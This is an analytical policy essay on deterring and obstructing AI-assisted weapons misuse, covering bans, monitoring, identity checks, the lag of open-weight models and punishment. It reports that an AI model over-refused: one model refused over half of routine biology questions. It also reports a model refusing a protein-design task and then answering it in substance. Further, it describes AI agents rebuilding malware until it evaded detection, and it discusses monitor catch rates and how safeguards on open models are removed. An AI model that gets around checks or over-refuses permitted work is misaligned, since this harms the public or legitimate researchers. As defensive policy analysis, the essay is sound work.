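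He expects intelligence that uncovers secret programmes to deter more than the ability to trace an attack, because it also affects states that plan to reveal the weapon once it is ready. What an AI company learns from its users mostly helps to uncover programmes. A grant application, for example, may reveal a project years before anyone could use the result. But exposure deters a government only if it expects others to act on it. In the first case, Anthropic shared what it found with governments but did not publicly name the country or the institution.

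States can respond to better attribution by making their weapons harder to trace. Lewis still counts this as a benefit, which he calls "deterrence by difficulty", because the precautions cost money and may force compromises in the weapon. A government also can't rule out that investigators will identify it ten years later with better methods. A state has far more money to spend on hiding than the thief in Sanchirico's account, but it also has to keep many more people quiet.

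Better attribution can weaken deterrence. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several potential attackers facing a defender who gets only an unreliable signal of who attacked. The defender wants to retaliate against only the attacker. In the model, fewer false alarms strengthen deterrence, but seeking too much certainty about who attacked can weaken it.

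As an invented example, suppose a defender retaliates whenever it is at least 75 percent sure of the culprit, and the available evidence makes it 80 percent sure. A guilty state can then expect retaliation every time. Suppose a new forensic test confirms guilt in half the cases where the suspect is guilty and never implicates an innocent suspect. When the test finds nothing, the defender's confidence drops from 80 percent to 67 percent, so it does not retaliate. The guilty state now escapes punishment half the time, even though the defender has more information. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender deters better if it can commit to a retaliation policy in advance.

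Deterrence also requires punishing culprits once they are identified. In 1961 Fred Iklé, who later ran the US arms control agency, published an article called "After Detection—What?" He thought arms control experts worried too much about catching violators and too little about what would happen next. Amanda Moodie Muldowney, who applies his argument to biological weapons in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, finds that it still holds up. Iklé had little faith in world opinion because people soon forget violations. He also predicted that violators would obstruct inspectors, accuse the other side of fabricating evidence, or claim that the other side cheated first. Muldowney writes that Russia has used all of these tactics in disputes over chemical and biological weapons.

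The victim may not want to retaliate either, because admitting an attack can reveal how weak its health system is, and retaliating could start a war. The Security Council may fail to punish even a well-known violation. Russia repeatedly vetoed attempts to condemn or sanction the Syrian government over its use of chemical weapons. Muldowney expects the Council to be blocked in the same way if a permanent member or its close ally is accused of using biological weapons. Such a state would have almost no chance of facing a collective penalty, even when the evidence is good, though a powerful victim such as the United States could still retaliate alone.

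Severe threats have sometimes worked on states. Nye credits the fear of retaliation with keeping Hitler from using chemical weapons against Britain and the United States. Japan did use them against China, which couldn't retaliate in kind. However, those threats concerned battlefield use, where there was little doubt about who had fired the weapon. It is much harder to deter secret laboratory research with threats.

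### What indictments and sanctions changed

Cyberattacks offer more evidence about punishing states, because they are frequent and governments have tried several responses. Many analysts once thought deterrence couldn't work online, since a hacker can hide behind computers in other countries. People do sometimes blame the wrong culprit, as when Russia was widely blamed for a large theft of customer data from the bank JPMorgan Chase, until US prosecutors identified a criminal gang in 2015.

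Nye replies that attribution is a matter of degree. A government can combine technical traces with spies and intercepted messages, and it doesn't need courtroom proof to impose sanctions. The attacker can deny everything but never knows how convincing the denial is. Persuading the public is harder because it may mean revealing secret sources. After North Korea hacked Sony Pictures in 2014, many technical experts doubted the American accusation until the press reported that US intelligence had access to North Korean networks. The leak gave away a valuable source.

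The best-known attempt to punish state hackers began in May 2014, when the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing trade secrets. No one expected China to hand them over. China responded by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues, which made the indictment look counterproductive. In the summer of 2015, the US government signaled that it was considering sanctions. That September, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Obama that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property for commercial gain.

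Nye thinks the threat of sanctions and the embarrassment of public accusation changed China's stated policy, and perhaps its behaviour. He cites a Financial Times report from April 2016 that Chinese hacking of American companies had declined. But sceptics pointed out that some theft continued, and hacking can also seem to decline when hackers get better at hiding it. The indictment and the threat of sanctions came within about a year of each other, so no one can say how much each contributed.

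This case was also unusually favourable to deterrence. The United States objected only to theft for commercial advantage, so China could give way without giving up political or military spying. Sanctions could also cost China more than the stolen trade secrets were worth, which fits Bentham's rule that the penalty should outweigh the profit. The same sanctions would not persuade a government to give up a biological weapon that it thinks will keep it in power.

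Russia's interference in the 2016 American election shows that the timing of a warning matters. President Obama reportedly warned President Putin in September, and the US sent another warning over a special hotline eight days before the vote. The hacking seemed to slow, and the administration called this a success for deterrence. Critics replied that the Russians had already got most of what they wanted.

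Public exposure has not stopped state hackers either. The September 2026 threat report describes an espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group with apparent ties to the Russian state. Its operators used Claude while targeting more than 20 organisations, including Ukrainian government bodies and drone makers. When security software detected one of their tools, AI agents rebuilt it until it went undetected. Public reporting had already exposed the group. The group might have done even more without that publicity, but it was not deterred.

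Some analysts conclude that governments have punished too little. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial*, a 2025 report on cyber deterrence, argues that defence alone isn't enough and that states should be held more accountable. It recommends common standards of evidence so that several countries can accept an attribution and respond together. Such standards would help reduce the kind of public doubt that followed the Sony attack, but an accused state's allies could still reject the evidence.

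Nye adds two restraints that don't require retaliation. One is entanglement, meaning that an attack would also hurt the attacker. A Chinese attack on the American power grid, for example, would damage a major customer for Chinese goods. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* also describes entanglement as a restraint on major states such as China. North Korea, by contrast, has few economic ties to lose. The other restraint is the damage to a state's reputation from breaking a widely shared norm, such as the taboo on biological weapons. Entanglement may be a stronger restraint for an infectious disease than for a computer virus, because a pandemic could easily reach the country that started it.

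### Officials, scientists and resellers

Agencies within a state can disagree about what it should do. In 2009 the Chinese military urged the government to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan by dumping China's dollar holdings. According to Nye, the central bank pointed out how much this would cost China, and the government sided with the bank. A threat of punishment that doesn't concern a weapons laboratory may likewise worry a ministry that depends on foreign trade.

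The scientists also have their own interests. Most of the scientists in Anthropic's cases were planning studies, writing grant applications or analysing data, as scientists do anywhere. They may want to publish abroad, attend conferences and work with foreign colleagues. A journal or a foreign government can deny them some of these opportunities without help from the police in their own country.

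Suppose a scientist values AI help at 20 and access to foreign journals and conferences at 300. He gives up the AI model once he thinks using it carries more than about a 7 percent chance of losing that access. If his superiors would impose a penalty of 50 for refusing to use it, the threshold rises to 70 divided by 300, or about 23 percent. The state's orders make him harder to deter, but a high enough chance of losing access would still deter him.

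Deterring one scientist helps little if the laboratory can assign the work to someone else, but sometimes no replacement is available. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that Iraq owned the equipment for large-scale production but couldn't use it properly until a suitable expert joined in the late 1980s. She considers hands-on expertise the main barrier to biological weapons and doubts that AI can supply it. If she is right, deterring a few specialists could set a programme back more than closing thousands of accounts, though this advantage will shrink if AI increasingly replaces such people.

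Governments can also prosecute individuals. Muldowney notes that Germany, France and Sweden have opened cases over Syrian chemical attacks under universal jurisdiction, which lets a country try certain crimes wherever they took place. These countries can't arrest a suspect who stays in Syria, but the risk of arrest may limit where he travels for the rest of his life. That risk matters more to a young biologist who hopes to work in Europe than to a head of state.

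Publishing scientists' names would be dangerous when their purpose is unclear. Records of their work would have made many Biopreparat researchers look guilty, even though they didn't know what they were part of. A scientist might also be punished at home for revealing state secrets to a foreign company. Anthropic notes that the toxin researcher inadvertently disclosed such information while writing progress reports with Claude. His government therefore has its own reason to keep researchers off foreign AI models, and it can punish them much more reliably than any foreign court can.

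Some people who work for states are freelancers. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team building software for armed drones, and the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Losing those accounts might hurt such a team more than it would hurt a government laboratory. But a ban can come too late, as it did for a consultant in Mali who had used Claude to build a mass surveillance system for the country's intelligence service. The system already ran on local models by the time Anthropic closed his account.

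Resellers have income to lose, so the effect of a ban on them depends on how soon the company finds their new accounts. Suppose a reseller earns $1,000 a day from selling access to Claude. If a ban takes the service offline for three days and it then runs for two months without interruption, the reseller loses $3,000 and earns about $60,000. If the company instead catches each new set of accounts after a week, the reseller is offline for three days in every ten and loses 30 percent of the income, along with any customers who get tired of the interruptions. However, the reseller would keep many of those customers by sending their questions to another company's model, and may then not mind losing access to Claude for a few days.

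## What monitoring achieves when punishment does not deter

A plotter who accepts death and a scientist whose government pays for his work have little reason to fear anything an AI company can do to them. The company can still obstruct them by refusing to help, slowing their work down, telling someone who can stop it, or cutting off their access. These measures work as long as they can't easily get the same help elsewhere.

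### Refusing, delaying, informing and removing

A refusal works only if the model recognises a harmful request and the user needs what it withholds. In April 2026 SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, examined early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the company's filters switched off. The model outscored every expert who had taken the same test of practical virology, so its help was worth withholding. But on some protein-design tasks it refused, then suggested an alternative that largely answered the original question. SecureBio's testers thought that the model's tendency to keep to general concepts probably limits how much it helps novices. Experienced scientists may want such general advice, though, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a later model gave experts meaningful help with research that could be misused. OpenAI's filters would probably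 have blocked some of these answers. Even so, refusals seem to be most useful against people with the least expertise.

A safeguard that someone eventually gets around can still delay them by months. The developers of Evo 2, an open model that works with genetic sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants from its training data. Someone with the right skills can train the model on that data later, so GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that such safeguards slow or deter adversaries but don't block them.

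Delay helps most if someone is looking for the plotter. If the police have a 5 percent chance of finding a plot each month, they would find 46 percent of 12-month projects and 60 percent of 18-month ones. A longer project also gives the plotter more time to run out of money or lose heart. If nobody is looking, making the project six months longer may only postpone the attack. It may not even postpone it, because AI keeps improving, and GovAI notes that general-purpose models can help people remove the safeguards from biological models.

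Monitoring can also lead to interdiction, which means stopping a plot after it is detected but before the attack. The company has to identify the user and tell the police, who have to act before the weapon is ready. The police can't act against a state laboratory, but foreign governments can use the information to watch its suppliers or prepare defences. Banning a user can spoil an investigation by warning them, much as the prospect of a raid prompted Aum Shinrikyo's subway attack. Quietly giving a suspect worse answers avoids this problem as long as the suspect doesn't notice.

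Removing access fails if the banned person can return under new accounts, as the operator who supplied virologists with Claude did within days. Even a ban that nobody could get around would achieve little if a rival's model were just as good.

### Does crime move around the corner?

Researchers have tested the same long-standing objection to policing, that dealers will move to the next corner if officers guard one. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 65 studies of extra policing at small high-crime places. Of the 78 programmes tested, 62 reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. Where researchers also measured crime in the surrounding streets, it was more likely to have fallen than risen, an effect criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

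One of the studies, in Jersey City, was designed to detect displacement. Police targeted a prostitution site, where offences fell by 45 percent, and a drug site, where they fell by 58 percent. Crime also fell in the surrounding blocks. Researchers watched the area and interviewed people the police had arrested, who confirmed that they hadn't moved their business nearby.

Policing one place sometimes moves crime to other places or times. Foot patrols in Philadelphia cut violent street crime by 23 percent and pushed some of it into neighbouring streets, though less than they prevented. In a trial covering 1,919 street segments in Bogotá, patrols pushed more property crime into nearby streets than they prevented. A police operation in Newark seemed to reduce shootings in the next block, while robbery moved to other streets and other hours.

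Most of these studies looked for displaced crime only a block or two away, so they would miss a thief who drove across town or took up fraud. A few looked for other kinds of displacement. In St. Louis, for example, researchers found no sign that people had switched from gun assaults to assaults without guns.

Crime probably stays put because a good location is hard to replace. Braga and colleagues describe a dark corner near a main road, with customers passing by and an abandoned building where dealers can hide their stock. The next corner may have none of these. By contrast, someone whom one AI company refuses can paste the same question into a rival's chatbot within a minute and may get an answer nearly as good.

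There is also less reason to expect a diffusion of benefits with software. A thief can't tell exactly where a patrol ends, so it makes sense to be careful on the next street too. Someone banned by one AI company may likewise suspect that the others are watching. But a person who runs a downloaded model offline knows that nobody is watching.

### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring. The developer can't ban users, fix safeguards in copies people already have, or recall the model. The remaining protection is that the best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, and several groups have measured the gap.

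*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), matched open models with closed models that performed about as well on hacking tasks, then compared their release dates. *Open-weight models*, a collection from the research institute Epoch AI, does much the same for hacking and general ability. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the US government's AI testing centre examined a single Chinese model in five fields.

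| Estimate | Ability | Date | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| NIST | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed. Estimates of the gap in general ability differ partly because they define catching up differently. The science blog *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) notes that Epoch's four-month figure uses a generous definition.

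The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. After Kimi finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, until recently Anthropic's flagship, in a popular ranking, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. British and American government testers were less impressed in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The testers still thought that Kimi could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access.

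There is no comparable estimate in months for biology, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields. The available evidence suggests a small gap between open and closed models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's open-weight model scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biology and troubleshooting. The leading Chinese open models did about as well. One test can't show that open models are equally good at guiding a long project, but it gives little reason to count on a large gap.

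Developers can train an open model to refuse harmful requests, though users can often undo this training. Beam, an American open-weight model from November 2026, refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection AI also judged that Beam's additional bioweapons risk was immaterial, given the open models already available. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer makes it, each release can add a little risk and raise the baseline for the next without any developer having to withhold anything.

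Switching to an open model may save money. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek. The largest models are too big for an ordinary computer, so most users would have to rent machines from a company that could check their identity. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the best closed models within a year, so users who want complete privacy would have to wait somewhat longer for the same capability than those who rent.

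### When a weaker model is still a gain

Banning a plotter from the best model forces him onto a weaker one that helps him less, but the company can no longer monitor him. Suppose that with the best monitored model he has a 10 percent chance of building a working weapon, and that the company's information gives police a 50 percent chance of stopping him before he uses it. His chance of carrying out the attack is then 5 percent. After a ban he uses an unmonitored model, and the chance that police stop him falls to 20 percent.

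The ban helps only if the weaker model gives him less than a 6.25 percent chance of building the weapon. At 4 percent, his overall chance falls to 3.2 percent, but at 8 percent it rises to 6.4 percent and the ban has made an attack more likely. The company would do best to keep him on a monitored model that helps him no more than the weaker one would. If the weaker model would give him a 4 percent chance, this would cut his overall chance to 2 percent, but he has little reason to stay once he notices how little the monitored model helps.

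The lag between closed and open models also provides only temporary protection. If a weapon requires a certain level of AI help, closed models will reach that level a few months before open ones. Monitoring can deny that help to most people during those months. Afterwards, anyone can download a model that provides it, however far ahead the closed models have moved.

AISI therefore treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. This can work repeatedly for software because each new generation of models finds new flaws. But the window can be very short. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. For biology, six months is a short time to develop a vaccine or build a system for detecting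 outbreaks, but it is long enough to tighten controls on laboratory supplies, which a plotter has to obtain physically.

### Identity checks, trusted access and shared bans

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written by Ryan Greenblatt and published by Redwood Research in 2024, describes how a company could make bans effective. The company would remove advanced biology from its ordinary model's training data and offer it only through a separate service, at perhaps five times the price. Users would have to submit a passport, to stop them from opening several accounts and to make prosecution possible. Several AI monitors would check each conversation, and staff would read the most suspicious ones. Anyone seeking a weapon would face a permanent ban, a report to the FBI and perhaps a lawsuit.

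Greenblatt argued that the monitors needn't be very good. If plotters need 100 answers and the monitors have a 5 percent chance of catching each request, the monitors will catch them before they get all 100 answers 99.4 percent of the time. This assumes that the requests are independent, which they rarely are. Someone who needs only ten answers has a 60 percent chance of getting them all. Even with a 99.4 percent chance of being caught, about one in 200 plotters would succeed. To address this, Greenblatt proposed shutting down the service or greatly improving the monitoring if more than three FBI investigations were open at once. The proposal also depends on nobody releasing an equally capable open-weight model, as Greenblatt acknowledged.

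Companies now review flagged conversations and refer some users to the authorities. They have also begun to restrict access. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* reports that OpenAI supplies GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model, to vetted biodefence partners. This is an example of trusted access, which gives approved users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. By August 2026, GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* listed access control among the five main safeguards in use. Anthropic considers identity checks necessary for advanced biology.

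Trusted access gives users more to lose from a ban and lets a company be stricter with everyone else. But checking someone's passport doesn't reveal what they intend to do. A virologist at a military institute has genuine credentials, so a company also has to decide which institutions and countries to trust.

Sharing ban information addresses a different weakness: a user banned by one company can still use the others. If a misuser spreads questions across four companies, each with an independent 36 percent chance of catching and banning them, the chance that all four do so is under 2 percent. If every company enforced the others' bans, a single detection would close all four accounts, and the chance of that would be 83 percent. Wrongful bans would also spread. With a 1 percent chance of a wrongful ban at each company, an innocent user of all four would have about a 4 percent chance of losing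 every account.

| Measure | What it adds | Who gets past it | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | A banned person can't simply open another account | People with stolen or state-supplied documents | They lose their anonymity |
| Trusted access | Only approved people get the riskiest help | Approved people with bad intentions | Independent and foreign researchers may not qualify |
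| Shared bans | A ban follows the person to other companies | Users of open-weight models | So does a mistake |
| Stored conversations | Investigators can connect requests made weeks apart | People whose requests never look suspicious | Another company holds their confidential work |

Shared bans depend on verified identities, because a company can't recognise a banned person who gave a false name. Anthropic has described sharing information about particular investigations, which is a more modest step than keeping a common list of banned people, and safer for anyone a company has banned by mistake.

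### Longer sentences

Governments could instead threaten harsher punishments, but the evidence from gun crime isn't encouraging. In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, compared AI to a firearm and said that federal prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences for crimes that AI had made significantly more dangerous. Longer sentences for gun crime had no apparent effect in Richmond, and only one of Abrams's four tests of such laws showed a clear effect. Penalties for biological weapons can also hardly be made more severe, since American law already allows life imprisonment for developing one or attempting to.

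Nagin also considers long sentences a poor way to keep offenders off the street, because people commit fewer crimes as they age. Released American prisoners aged 40 or over had a 56 percent lower rate of rearrest for violent crime than those aged 24 or under. That argument is weaker for a weapon maker, since a 60-year-old virologist who still believes in the cause may be as dangerous as a young one. A long sentence for such a person could be justified to prevent further crimes, even if it deterred nobody.

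A law that let police act earlier would probably do more than a longer sentence. Someone who has only asked an AI model about pathogens may not have committed a crime, so a referral to police can end with a warning. Legislators could make it an offence to use a false identity to get into a restricted biology service, so that prosecutors could bring charges before a weapon exists. This would make punishment more certain without criminalising curious students, because the offence would require deception.

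The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which US Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February 2026, relies mainly on denial. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes the bill as the most significant policy development it covers. The bill would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Unlike chatbot monitoring, such screening also hinders a plotter who got all his advice from a downloaded model.

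### What legitimate users pay

Safeguards against misuse also obstruct legitimate use, and Anderljung and Hazell explain in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that they usually obstruct more of it the earlier they intervene. Punishing someone who made a harmful image affects only that person, while a model that can't produce such images is also less useful to artists. Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer later measures where these are enough. Later measures clearly aren't enough for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, and the two accept even blunt restrictions if the harm is severe.

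Biologists bear much of the burden of unnecessary refusals. SecureBio found that one of Anthropic's older models, Claude Opus 4, refused more than half the questions on a test of standard laboratory methods. The cause is often a crude filter. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, 2026) found that most refusals came from filters that the companies applied before the model began to reason about the task. Models that had room to reason showed potential to identify more of the real threats. Better judgement by models might therefore both help researchers and improve security.

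Bans can also deter innocent people more than dangerous ones. The expected cost of a ban is $50 for the biologist with a verified identity, who has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being banned by mistake, and $11 for the misuser with a throwaway account, who is much more likely to be banned. If the answer to a borderline question is worth $30 to each of them, the misuser will ask it and the biologist won't.

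Defenders of monitoring can reply that a company doesn't have to ban people on weak evidence. It can block a single answer and ask the user to explain, and someone with trusted access can expect a phone call before a ban. Anderljung and Hazell add that a company can leave other users almost unaffected if it acts only against people who repeatedly produce harmful content. Applying the strictest checks only to questions about advanced biology would also spare the great majority of users, who never ask about it.

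Supporters of monitoring can also point to the size of the harm it might prevent. If monitoring cut the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in 100,000, it would save ten lives a year on average. But a filter that delayed a vaccine could cause more deaths than that. The comparison depends heavily on the chance of an attack, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it.

David Stiefel, who directs biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, uses actual cases to defend safeguards in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*. He finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the misuse described in its September 2026 report, then used what it learned to improve its safeguards. He is right that nobody could have investigated these users without monitoring. But detecting misuse does not always prevent it. In the first of the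 biology cases, the research continued after the ban.

Greenblatt suggests that companies should tell users not to expect privacy when they use powerful models, much as people know that emails to a contractor aren't private. That seems fair for a specialised virology service, but it is harder to accept for a general chatbot, because people tell it about their illnesses and troubles at work. A warning also didn't reassure the banks and hospitals that objected to Anthropic's storage rule.

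Some of these users will move to open-weight models, where nobody reads their conversations. Most of them will do no harm there, and keeping confidential data in-house is a good reason to move. But the shift makes dangerous people harder to find. Police investigating a suspicious laboratory order could treat a private model as another warning sign if only a few biologists ran one, but it would be of little use as a sign once thousands did so to avoid filters and mistaken bans.
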